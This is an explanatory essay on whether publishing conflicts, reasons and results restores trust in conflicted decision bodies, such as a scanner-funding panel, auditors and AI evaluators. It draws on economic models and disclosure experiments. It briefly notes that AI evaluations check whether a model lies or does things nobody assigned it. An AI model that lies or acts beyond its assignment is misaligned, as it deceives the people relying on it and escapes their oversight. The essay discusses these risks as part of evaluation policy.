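# Does publishing evaluations and reasons restore trust when those who decide have conflicts of interest?

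## What publication is expected to repair

Some people make decisions on behalf of others and stand to gain from what they decide. For example, an accountant may audit a company that also buys consulting from his firm, or a doctor may test a drug whose maker pays her fees. When outsiders find out and lose trust, the usual remedy is to require the deciders to publish their ties, their criteria, their reasons or the results of their decisions. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that nearly every policy against conflicts of interest in business, government, the media or universities relies partly or entirely on disclosure.

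Institutions use the same remedy when the suspicion is vaguer. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty and polls in many countries showed falling trust, the European Union began to publish votes in its Council of Ministers, widened access to documents and broadcast ministers' meetings on the web, according to de Fine Licht and Naurin's *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (2010). In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a document that President Trump unveiled, promising among other things to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

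In a public crisis, according to Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), people often lose trust more because governments shut them out of the reasoning than because they disagree with the policy. The hope is that including them in the reasoning will restore trust. A decision body here means any panel, board, committee or company unit that evaluates, approves or allocates on behalf of others. Publication might lead people to trust such a body more, or it might make the body deserve more trust, and either can happen without the other.

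### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or institutional stake that could bias a judgement which others trust someone to make impartially. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on medicine, distinguishes the primary interest a person is there to serve, such as a patient's health, from secondary interests, which are usually money but also include promotion, reputation and favours to friends. It defines a conflict as the circumstances in which a secondary interest might outweigh the primary one. A researcher who buys shares in the firm whose drug she is testing therefore has a conflict from that day, whether or not the shares bias her work, and she may not know if they do.

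Conflicts of interest vary in severity. Undue influence is more likely when the stake is more valuable, the relationship is longer or closer, or the person has more latitude in deciding. The possible harm depends on what is at risk, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the decider is. Publication mainly affects accountability. Criteria that a body publishes in advance may also reduce its latitude a little, but publication does not change the size of the stake. Separating the stake from the decision requires another measure, such as recusal, in which the conflicted member withdraws.

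Official definitions differ on whether perceived conflicts of interest are a separate category. The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, from Australia, lists actual, potential and perceived conflicts. The National Academies reject the distinction between actual and perceived conflicts. Outsiders can't see motives, so every conflict is partly a matter of appearance. Someone who has distorted a judgement for money has gone beyond a conflict of interest and committed misconduct.

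People accused of a conflict of interest often ask to be judged on their decisions rather than their finances. The National Academies answer that most of the people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. Publishing reasons and results is meant to make the request fair by letting others judge the decision. The same objections therefore apply to publication. It needs competent readers who can judge the decision before it does damage, and it will settle the least where the call was close.

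### Four things a body can publish

Suppose a panel of seven doctors divides a region's yearly fund for hospital scanners, and three of them work at hospitals that apply. The panel could publish any of the following.

| Term | What the scanner panel would publish | What an outsider could check with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict disclosure | Which members have ties to which hospitals | Whose opinion to discount |
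| Rationale disclosure | The scoring rules, and a page of reasons for each award | Whether the reasons support the award, and whether one rule covered every bid |
| Process disclosure | Minutes, a transcript or a recording of the meeting | Whether the stated reasons were the ones that moved the vote |
| Results disclosure | The scores of every bid and, later, how many patients each scanner served | Whether the panel chose well |

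Jane Mansbridge of Harvard drew the distinction between rationale and process. A post by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) quotes her recommending openness about reasons and the facts behind them, instead of full openness. In practice, the deciding body would meet in private and fully explain its decision afterward. Results can be either test scores that the body had when it decided or consequences that may take years to appear.

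Disclosing how a decision was made does not always disclose the reasons for it. *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) roughly ranks kinds of openness, usually placing openness about process above openness about reasons because an outsider who sees the deliberation generally sees the reasons too. But the paper's best example suggests an exception. In a sketch from the comedy show *Little Britain*, an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces "Computer says no." If she turned the screen round and showed the claimant a vast, unreadable algorithm, she would have disclosed the whole process without giving a reason.

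It also matters who controls the release. Most bodies publish information about themselves, so they can improve appearances first, which de Fine Licht and Naurin call window dressing. They can also move the real discussions out of view. After television cameras were introduced at EU Council meetings, the commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight", because long private lunches now preceded the meetings. Swedish officials know that most of what they write will become public, and their habit of settling things orally led one critic to describe the constitutional right of access as a right "to examine empty cabinets". A body has no such chance to prepare when reporters or whistle-blowers release the information. An outside examiner's report falls in between if it goes through redaction, the removal of material before publication at the request of the party under evaluation.

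### Trust, and deserving it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Trust is held by the people who watch a decision body, while the body itself is trustworthy to the degree that it is honest, competent and reliable, whatever anyone believes about it. People also usually trust a body to do particular things. Residents may trust the scanner panel to read a technical bid correctly but not to be fair to small hospitals.

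Warranted trust is trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) contains a test for it, written for AI models but usable on committees. Imagine changing how trustworthy the thing is, and ask whether people's trust would change as a result. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted, even if nobody ever comes to grief by it. Trust can therefore be at the right level by luck, a possibility that *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows for. Distrust works the same way: it is warranted when it comes from real failings. (Philosophers sometimes use "warranted" more loosely, to include trust that rests on good evidence and turns out to be misplaced.)

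Suppose the scanner panel responds to complaints by publishing its scoring rules and a page of clear, courteous reasons for every award. Residents who used to grumble begin to say that the panel seems fair. But the three conflicted members still trade votes before the meeting, a secretary writes the reasons afterwards, and every scanner goes where it would have gone anyway. Residents trust the panel more, although it is no more trustworthy than before. Their new trust also fails the test, because an honest panel would have published much the same pages and gained just as much trust.

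Suppose a local reporter then gets each member's scores, the scores reveal the trading, and trust drops. Most institutions that promise openness would count that drop as a failure, but it is the first time in the story that trust matches the facts. De Fine Licht and Naurin also allow that a loss of legitimacy may be a very good thing when openness exposes corruption.

Perceived legitimacy is people's willingness to accept a decision and the body that made it, even when the outcome goes against them. A hospital that loses its bid may think the panel mediocre but still accept its right to choose, which is legitimacy with very little trust. People can also trust decision-makers without seeing them as legitimate, for example if they think the doctors are entirely honest but believe elected councillors should be spending the money.

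### From publication to trust

The claim that publication restores trust, in the version worth having, is a claim about a sequence.

1. The body publishes.
2. Someone able to judge the material reads it.
3. Errors or bias become visible to that reader.
4. Someone can act on them, by reversing the decision, say, or replacing a member.
5. The body behaves better.
6. The public notices, and trusts it more.

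Each step depends on the ones before it. If each of the five steps after publication had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The steps surely aren't independent, since a body that expects no competent reader will publish differently, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how uncertain the outcome remains even when a body promises to publish.

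Publication can bypass the middle steps of the sequence in two ways. The first is deterrence. Loewenstein and colleagues explain that, in principle, people who hear of an adviser's conflict can discount the advice, and an adviser who foresees this has a reason to avoid the conflict. The body then improves before anyone has caught it doing anything wrong. In the second, publishing raises trust directly, without anyone reading the material or the body reforming. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that part of the benefit of openness comes from people's approval of openness itself, so a body can gain that part by appearing open.

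O'Neill says in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that accountability should make institutions perform better and give non-experts evidence for deciding whom to trust. These aims correspond to the last two steps. The scanner panel's pages of reasons achieved neither, but a system can also achieve the first and fail at the second, for example when a sound audit produces a report that only auditors can follow.

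Most of the public gets the evidence second-hand. In a lecture on trust that the University of Cambridge has put online, the speaker observes that we don't need trust where we have proofs. An expert who gets the panel's raw scores and adds them up again has a proof, or something close to one. Everyone else has to rely on the expert's word, so they also have to ask who pays the expert.

### The same problem in AI

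An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to NPR, researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They may want to know whether it could help someone build a bioweapon, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned it. The results can lead a developer to add safeguards or postpone a release. Much of this testing takes place inside the company that hopes to sell the model. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Writing the test gives a company latitude, because an easy test, accurately reported, can mislead as much as a false score. Stanford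 HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* therefore tells policymakers to ask what the developer claims, what it actually tested, and what evidence connects the two.

A system card is the document in which a developer reports evaluations and safeguards when it releases a model. It is mostly results disclosure, and the company selling the model writes it and chooses what to include. NPR notes that details of how the company got its results can be scant. A risk report is a developer's published argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level, which makes it a form of rationale disclosure. The conflict of interest is stronger here, because a developer that concluded the risk was too high would have to hold back its own product.

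This is why there is demand for third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its claims. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls such evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. But they depend on the developer for access. NPR reports that METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company staff. METR also says it takes no other payment from the companies.

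Outside evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An embedded evaluator has staff working inside the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes giving such evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, with public reports on whether the developer's safety claims hold up. Apollo is preparing to take on such work. Working inside the company lets an evaluator see more but also brings it closer to the company. When the consultancy Accenture became the first firm to announce an embedded partnership, with Anthropic, it already had a separate business relationship promoting Anthropic's tools to corporate customers.

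Compute allocation means deciding who may use scarce computing power, and for what. If a panel of researchers decides for a public programme, they may be judging bids from colleagues, rivals or their own departments. Inside a company, the managers who divide chips between products and safety research may also be responsible for revenue.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Theorists start from what decision-makers want and what outsiders can observe, then work out how each side would behave. This is the easiest way to find a step that ought to fail, but it doesn't measure how often real people behave as the model assumes.

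Experimenters can randomly assign people to see a publication or not, so any difference in trust between the groups, beyond chance, must come from the publication. They can also set how honest the adviser or panel is, which nobody can do with a ministry, and so test whether people trust honest advisers and panels more. But they can rarely fit into an hour's session the slower process in which someone acts on an exposed error and the institution reforms.

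Surveys can establish whom people say they trust, but O'Neill warns against inferring from the answers who is trustworthy. She compares that inference to the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and replies that "they jolly well can".

Researchers can observe every step with real stakes only in real institutions that had to publish, but much else changes at the same time. De Fine Licht and Naurin say too many other factors were involved in the EU's reforms to tell how openness affected the Union's legitimacy. It helps to compare bodies that had to publish with similar ones that did not.

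The evidence on AI is recent and consists largely of documents and single cases. Readers can check whether a system card gives a competent outsider enough information to judge the model, and a dispute between an evaluator and a company can show exactly where the process failed. Neither shows how often the process fails, and outsiders know only about the disputes that somebody made public.

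## What theory predicts about publishing reasons and results

Economists study publication by modeling a sender who knows something, such as a seller or an adviser, and a receiver who must decide based on what the sender reveals. The sender usually has a conflict of interest. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most of these studies assume either that the sender can withhold information but can't lie, or that the receiver can't check anything the sender says. These two assumptions lead to nearly opposite predictions about what a conflicted sender will reveal.

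### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of zero to 100 apples and knows how many each box holds. He may leave a box unlabelled, but he can't label it falsely, because buyers can count the apples afterwards for free. If a box holds 100 apples, he will label it. Buyers can then infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so he has a reason to label a box of 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until only an empty box gives him nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this process unravelling.

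Buyers learn the truth even though the seller is entirely selfish and everyone knows it. If unravelling worked everywhere, a known conflict of interest would do little harm to the flow of information. Unravelling would not improve the decisions themselves, but people would trust them as much as their quality warranted.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data about his product, but the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) recounts Ronald Dye's 1985 finding that unravelling stops if the sender might not have the information.

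The apples show how much this matters. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and half of all sellers have never counted. Buyers can't tell whether the seller of an unlabelled box is ignorant or hiding something, so they pay for its average contents. Call that average *t*. Sellers who have counted fewer than *t* apples stay silent. The uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average and the hidden ones *t*/2, so

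*t* = (½ × 50 + ½ × *t*/100 × *t*/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × *t*/100).

The solution is about 41, so sellers who have counted fewer than 41 apples can stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from sellers who haven't counted. Even if only one seller in ten hasn't counted, the threshold is about 24.

An AI developer that publishes nothing about a dangerous capability may likewise have hidden a bad result or never have run the test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example from politics. Alberto Gonzales, then the US attorney general, told senators in 2007 that he could not recall events they asked about, and his motives are still unclear. If developers only have a duty to publish results, they can still say they never ran the test. Requiring them to run a named test by a certain date removes that excuse.

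Unravelling can also stop because readers have limited time. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can absorb only a few observations, the salesman can end up reporting only his most favourable ones. A company with forty test results and readers who can follow five would report its best five. This would fool less careful readers. Rational readers would assume that the other thirty-five were no better than the worst of those five, so they would not be fooled, but they would not learn much either.

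When a claim is too hard to check, Grossman suggests that the seller can instead offer a warranty on something buyers will eventually see. A lawyer can't easily prove that he is good, but he can charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. Buyers then become suspicious of sellers who offer less than full coverage. An evaluator could similarly agree to pay if a model it passed later caused a specified harm. But the harm would have to be visible and traceable to the model, and the evaluator would need enough money to pay, which is doubtful for the disasters people fear most.

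### Claims that nobody can check

A developer's overall judgement that its model is safe enough is much harder to check than a number of apples. Economists call claims "cheap talk" when they can be made without expense or penalty and nobody can verify them. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that a biased expert can still convey some information this way, but only in broad categories, and that the expert can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

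In the standard version of their game, the truth is a number, such as a safety score, that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The expert knows the score. The decision-maker wants to act on that score, but the expert wants her to act as if it were 10 points higher. He can't credibly report the exact score, because if she believed him he would add 10, and if she subtracted 10 to correct for that, he would add 20.

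He can, however, credibly say whether the score is above or below 30. When she hears "below", she acts on the middle of that range, 15, and when she hears "above", she acts on 65. An expert who sees exactly 30 wants her to act on 40, which is 25 points from either action, so he is indifferent. He prefers to say "below" for any lower score and "above" for any higher one. He would sometimes gain by misreporting on any finer scale. If his bias were one point, he could credibly use seven grades, and if it were 25 points or more, he could convey nothing. A conflicted evaluator's uncheckable score may therefore contain no more information than a pass or a fail, even if it is reported to several decimal places.

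Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found many situations in which both the expert and the decision-maker do better if the expert's bias stays hidden. Suppose that half of experts want the action 10 points too high and half want it 10 points too low, and the decision-maker can't tell them apart. If she knew that an expert leaned upward, she would allow for exaggeration when he said "high" and choose 65. Without knowing, she chooses 74. That is too high for an upward-leaning expert who sees a score of 35 and wants 45, so he now says "low". The score above which he says "high" rises from 30 to 40, so his answer splits the scale more evenly and tells her more. By symmetry, the dividing line for an expert who leans downward moves from 70 to 60. Her typical error (the root mean square) falls from about 17.6 points to about 16.0.

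The gain is small and depends on several conditions. The bias can't be too large, and the decision-maker must be unsure about it. That may describe the scanner panel, where one member works for a bidding hospital and another for its rival, but it hardly describes a developer that tests its own product, since everyone knows which result the company wants. The game also assumes that the expert's bias is fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that an expert who has to disclose a conflict will get rid of it.

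The result changes again if the expert can't lie about the evidence. In Li and Liu's preliminary draft, the expert can withhold a finding but can't falsify it, and sometimes he has no finding. Once readers know that he is biased upward, they treat his silence as a sign of bad news. This pushes him to reveal what he knows, but it misleads readers when he is silent because he has no finding. Disclosing the bias does harm on balance only if the bias is small and the expert seldom has a finding. If he always has one, disclosure helps. So conflict disclosure works best alongside checkable evidence from someone who has certainly done the tests.

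All of these games assume that people draw the right inferences. Kartal and Tremewan (2018) describe a common worry that they don't, and that a decision-maker who hears of a financial tie will dismiss even truthful advice. Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, found that people playing a game in which an expert recommends one of two options behaved largely as cheap-talk theory predicts. This gives some reassurance about the assumption in simple cases. Li and Liu (2024), in *Disclosure of conflicts of interest*, reviewed the theory and the experiments and claimed only preliminary lessons for policy.

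### Publishing what experts do, and how it turns out

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Prat studies experts who have no stake in the outcome and care only about appearing competent. He distinguishes information about an expert's action from information about its consequence, and finds that publishing the action can make decisions worse.

His numerical example fits an inspector who must say whether a machine has a hidden flaw. Half of machines have one, and half of inspectors are able, but no inspector knows whether he is able. An able inspector always detects a flaw, but on a sound machine he guesses at random. The other inspectors guess at random on every machine. If all inspectors report their honest impression, they are right five times out of eight.

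If the public learns only whether the inspector was right, a correct report raises the estimated chance that he is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. He therefore does best to report his honest impression.

Now suppose the public also sees what he reported. If the machine was flawed, the chance that he is able becomes 2/3 if he reported the flaw and zero if he missed it. If the machine was sound, the chance stays at 1/2 whatever he reported. An inspector who thinks the machine is sound can therefore only gain by reporting a flaw, so inspectors stop reporting honestly. If every inspector reports a flaw, they are right half the time, and the public learns nothing about which of them are able.

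The problem arises because one answer makes an inspector look much more able than the other answer does. If able inspectors were also right about at least three-quarters of sound machines, inspectors would still report honestly, and seeing their reports would help the public identify the able ones without making decisions worse.

Experts also conform less when the public is more likely to see the consequences, because a wrong answer then hurts their reputation. Prat concludes that a body should not reveal an action before its consequences are visible. Central banks that release transcripts of their meetings years later roughly follow this rule. He also cites a study that found American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund managers explain their strategies directly to professional investors, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The finding fits his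 theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Prat's argument supports private deliberation only for experts whose sole temptation is to look clever. An evaluator who gains from a pass is also tempted to grant one, and secrecy about how he reached the verdict makes that easier. The case for privacy therefore weakens as the evaluator's stake in the verdict grows.

Publishing consequences can backfire too. *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that it may push an expert towards the answer most likely to be correct when a different answer would be safer. A published record therefore helps only if it weights mistakes by the harm they do. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If people will judge him by whether he turns out to be right, he does best to pass it, because he will be right nine times in ten. But if releasing an unsafe model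 does a hundred times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the expected harm is 10 units if he passes the model and 0.9 if he refuses it.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin began with a moral problem. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), they asked why a patient should accept an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment when reasonable people disagree about whose needs come first. Since no agreed principle can settle such cases, they proposed a fair procedure, which they called accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

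1. Publicity: the body makes its decisions and its reasons public.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.
3. Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: someone makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

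The scanner panel meets the first condition when it publishes its reasons for each award. Publication also makes it easier to judge whether the panel meets the second, because people can only object to reasons they have seen. But a hospital that finds a mistake in its score also needs a way to appeal and someone who can make the panel respond. Without appeal and enforcement, people may learn of a mistake from the published reasons but be unable to get it corrected.

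The relevance condition is weaker than it looks when members have conflicts of interest, because it can keep bad reasons out of the published explanation without stopping them from influencing the vote. A member who voted for a hospital because it employs him will instead write that it serves a large rural area, which is relevant and may be true.

Daniels and Sabin's framework offers a partial defence against conflicts of interest, because published reasons build up over time, like case law. If the panel cites rural need for one hospital in March, it has to explain why rural need did not help another in June. A conflicted panel can invent a good reason for any single award, but it will have more trouble inventing consistent reasons for fifty. Readers will only notice the inconsistency if the panel publishes its refusals too.

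### Aiming at trustworthiness

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, O'Neill argues that people should trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else, so institutions should not aim to raise trust in general. All an institution can do, in her view, is be trustworthy and give others usable evidence that it is.

O'Neill doubts that openness does either of these on its own. Openness removes secrecy, but it is deception that damages trust, and people who know that the public will read everything they write may become more evasive. Grossman's optimistic result assumes that people cannot lie, while O'Neill worries about what happens when they can lie or mislead. She prefers that independent people with enough time and expertise inspect the work and report on it in terms that others can use.

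Trust arguably matters in its own right, since a vaccine programme run by honest and competent doctors still fails if parents stay away. O'Neill can accept this, because she would offer the parents better evidence, but a body that has earned trust still can't ignore whether people trust it. A lie is also harder to maintain in writing than in conversation, because someone may later compare the document with the facts. And someone has to choose and pay O'Neill's independent inspectors, so the original conflict of interest may return in the appointment.

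### Reasons written for outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a more fundamental objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021). Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can understand. If they have to justify themselves to the public, they may deceive it by publishing reasons other than the ones they act on. Or they may act only on reasons the public can understand, which is honest but wastes their expertise.

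An experienced radiologist on the scanner panel might doubt that the team at a hospital with a strong bid could run the machine well. Her doubt comes from years of watching such teams, but she can't explain it in a way that a newspaper reader would accept. She could vote against the bid and cite the hospital's distance from the nearest motorway, or she could ignore her doubt and vote by distance from then on. The panel would look equally transparent either way. In the second case its published reasons would be its real ones, but the scanners would go to worse places.

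Nguyen argues that the pressure of publicity damages good judgement, but he accepts that it also exposes bias and corruption, so he doesn't conclude that experts should be left alone. How much judgement is worth sacrificing to expose bias depends on how far people can rely on that judgement. A hunch that an expert can't explain deserves some deference if she has nothing to gain, but much less if she works for a rival bidder, because bias can produce a hunch that feels the same to her.

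The body could also reduce the damage by giving its full reasons to outside experts and a shorter account to everyone else. The radiologist could then explain her doubt to other radiologists, though they would need to be free of the same conflicts. Alternatively, the body could publish results, so that people could see three years later whether the hospitals she favoured used their scanners well, even if they didn't understand her reasons.

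### What a pass is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a conflict of interest reduces the value of an evaluation, and how much of that loss publication can recover. Suppose 1,000 AI models are evaluated, of which 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe. Every evaluator passes 90% of the safe models, or 720. Evaluators differ only in how many unsafe models they pass.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and an independent evaluator and a conflicted one would each pass 720 of the 800 safe models. The independent evaluator passes 20% of the unsafe models, or 40, so a model that passes has a 40/760 chance of being unsafe, or about 5%. The conflicted evaluator passes 70% of the unsafe models, or 140, so the chance is 140/860, or about 16%. A pass from the conflicted evaluator therefore lowers the chance only slightly from the 20% it was before testing.

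Suppose next that the conflicted evaluator has to publish its evidence, and that competent outsiders use it to overturn half of the false passes and none of the true ones. Of the 790 models that still pass, 70 (about 9%) are unsafe.

| Evaluator | Unsafe models passed | All models passed | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 40 | 760 | about 5% |
| Conflicted, publishes nothing | 140 | 860 | about 16% |
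| Conflicted, publishes evidence that outsiders can act on | 70 | 790 | about 9% |

In this example, publication removes nearly half of the risk that a passed model is unsafe, but independence removes more. Outsiders would have to overturn 100 of the 140 false passes, or about 71%, for correction alone to match the independent evaluator. With deterrence, a lower overturn rate could be enough. If fear of exposure also led the conflicted evaluator to pass only 40% of unsafe models, it would pass 80 of them. Outsiders would overturn half, and the remaining 40 would bring the chance that a passed model is unsafe back to about 5%.

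The calculation assumes that outsiders' objections can get a pass withdrawn. If outsiders read the evidence and object but nobody has to withdraw the pass, the risk stays at 16%. Readers who know about the errors can distrust those particular passes, but the unsafe models are still released. If the public only hears that the evaluator now publishes its evidence, and trusts its passes as much as an independent evaluator's, people will think the risk is 5% when it is 16%.

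Redaction pushes the share of passed models that are unsafe from 9% back towards 16%. If it hides the evidence against half of the false passes that outsiders could otherwise catch, they overturn only 35, which leaves 105 unsafe models among 825 passes, or about 13%. If it hides the evidence against all of them, the share is 16% again, as if the evaluator had published nothing. The number of pages removed is a poor measure of the harm, because the company that requests the cuts has the most reason to remove the few pages that would overturn its pass.

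Readers can't assume the worst about every redacted paragraph, as Grossman's buyers would, because companies also have legitimate reasons to redact, such as keeping instructions for a weapon out of print. A company can therefore hide a bad result among legitimate redactions. An independent reviewer who sees the full report and says publicly whether the redactions change its conclusion would make this harder.

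## Experiments on disclosing the conflict itself

Researchers in psychology and accounting have tested whether people respond to a disclosed conflict of interest as the economic models assume. They paid volunteers to give and receive advice, and told only some of the recipients about the adviser's stake.

### The coin jars

Much of this work responds to an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in detail. Each of the 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, played either an adviser or an estimator. In each of six rounds, the estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Before guessing, they read a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.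 Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were off by more than $5.

In one condition, advisers earned money on the same scale as the estimators, and the estimators knew this. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimate rose above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of these, estimators learned nothing about the adviser's pay; in the other, they saw a note in large bold type, directly under the advice, explaining that the adviser gained from high estimates.

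| Average across the six jars (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about their stake. The warned estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. The advice they received was nearly $8 higher than the advice from advisers with no conflict, but they discounted it by only about $4 more than the estimators who had those advisers.

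Some of their guesses were far too high and others far too low, but the average, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Disclosure clearly increased the size of their errors. Its effect on their pay fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Cain acknowledges a weakness in the design. People tended to undervalue the jars, so a hidden conflict did estimators almost no harm, and an estimator who sensibly marked down the advice could end up further from the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators had better information and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advice averaged about $204,000 from advisers with no conflict, $236,000 from those with a hidden conflict and $255,000 from those with a disclosed one. The warned estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them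 more accurate. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on pay to those in the first experiment.

### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners discount too little

Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is moral licensing. Most advisers are restrained by some sense of duty to the person they advise, but once that person knows about the conflict, misleading her feels more like fair play. The second is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who wants a listener to settle on $20 and expects her to subtract $4 will suggest $24. The coin-jar results fit both explanations and can't show how much each contributed.

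For listeners, Cain points to anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to stay close to a number they have just seen. In an unpublished experiment, he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have had some motive. The students could win money for accuracy, but their answers still followed the figures, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

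A listener also has the difficult task of judging how much the stake has biased this particular adviser. People tend to think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, so they may not discount advice from someone who seems honest but is unknowingly biased. Patients often accept that gifts might sway doctors in general, but few believe it of their own doctor. Disclosure may even raise trust if a patient takes her doctor's ties to a drug company as a sign of openness or expertise.

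### Following advice one distrusts

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that disclosure can make people more likely to follow advice even as they trust it less. For the first of their six experiments, they recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them with strangers. In each pair, an adviser recommended one of two lotteries, and a chooser then picked one. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Conflicted advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked lottery B. Some had to disclose this by hand on the advice form, and others had to keep it to themselves. Choosers could see all the prizes and chose in front of the adviser.

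The table gives the share of choosers with conflicted advisers who took the worse lottery.

| Version of the experiment | Adviser keeps quiet | Adviser discloses in person | Experimenters disclose instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 42% | 76% | – |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | – |
| Disclosure by a note | – | 75% | 53% |
| Disclosure by a note, varying what the adviser knows | – | 77% | 60% if the adviser knows about the note, 43% if not |
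| Chooser decides in private | 12% | 42% | – |
| Each lottery includes a prize only the adviser knows | 55% | 82% | – |

Choosers who heard about the stake from the adviser were less likely to believe the adviser had put the choosers' interests first. But they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a beggar's request.

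Some choosers may have taken B out of kindness, since both people won something if they did. One variation makes it less likely that kindness is the full explanation. After hearing a disclosure, 71% of choosers took B in front of the adviser, but only 41% stuck with it when they could reconsider alone. The adviser still lost the reward if a chooser switched, so kindness alone would have given choosers little reason to change their minds.

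The experiments suggest having someone other than the adviser disclose the conflict, and letting people decide in private or change their minds later. These measures reduce the pressure, but the experiments don't show that they make disclosure better than silence. The two experiments that used notes had no condition in which choosers heard nothing about the stake. When choosers decided in private, disclosure still raised the share who took the worse lottery from 12% to 42%. In all but the last version, choosers could also see for themselves that B was worse, so they had less to gain from a warning than a patient who can't judge a treatment.

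Disclosure did not make the advisers' recommendations significantly worse here. In the basic version, 77% of conflicted advisers recommended B when their stake was hidden and 88% when they disclosed it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the advisers' own choices gave a hint of moral licensing. When the chooser took B, the adviser could privately enter either lottery. Only 33% of those with a hidden stake chose A, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed theirs. Advisers whose stake was hidden may have been trying to persuade themselves that B was a good choice. With larger prizes, this difference was in the same direction but not significant.

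Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, mention a related pressure that psychologists call insinuation anxiety, the worry about seeming to distrust the adviser. A patient can normally turn down a clinical trial for many reasons, but once her doctor has mentioned a referral fee, refusing may look like an accusation.

The same three researchers later tested it in four experiments. In three of them, people imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor. Disclosure lowered their trust and increased their worry that refusing the doctor's advice would suggest they thought the doctor was biased. The worry was just as strong when they knew the law required the disclosure, but somewhat weaker when a receptionist handed them the information. Disclosure made people less willing to follow the advice in two of these three experiments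 and did not make them more willing in the other.

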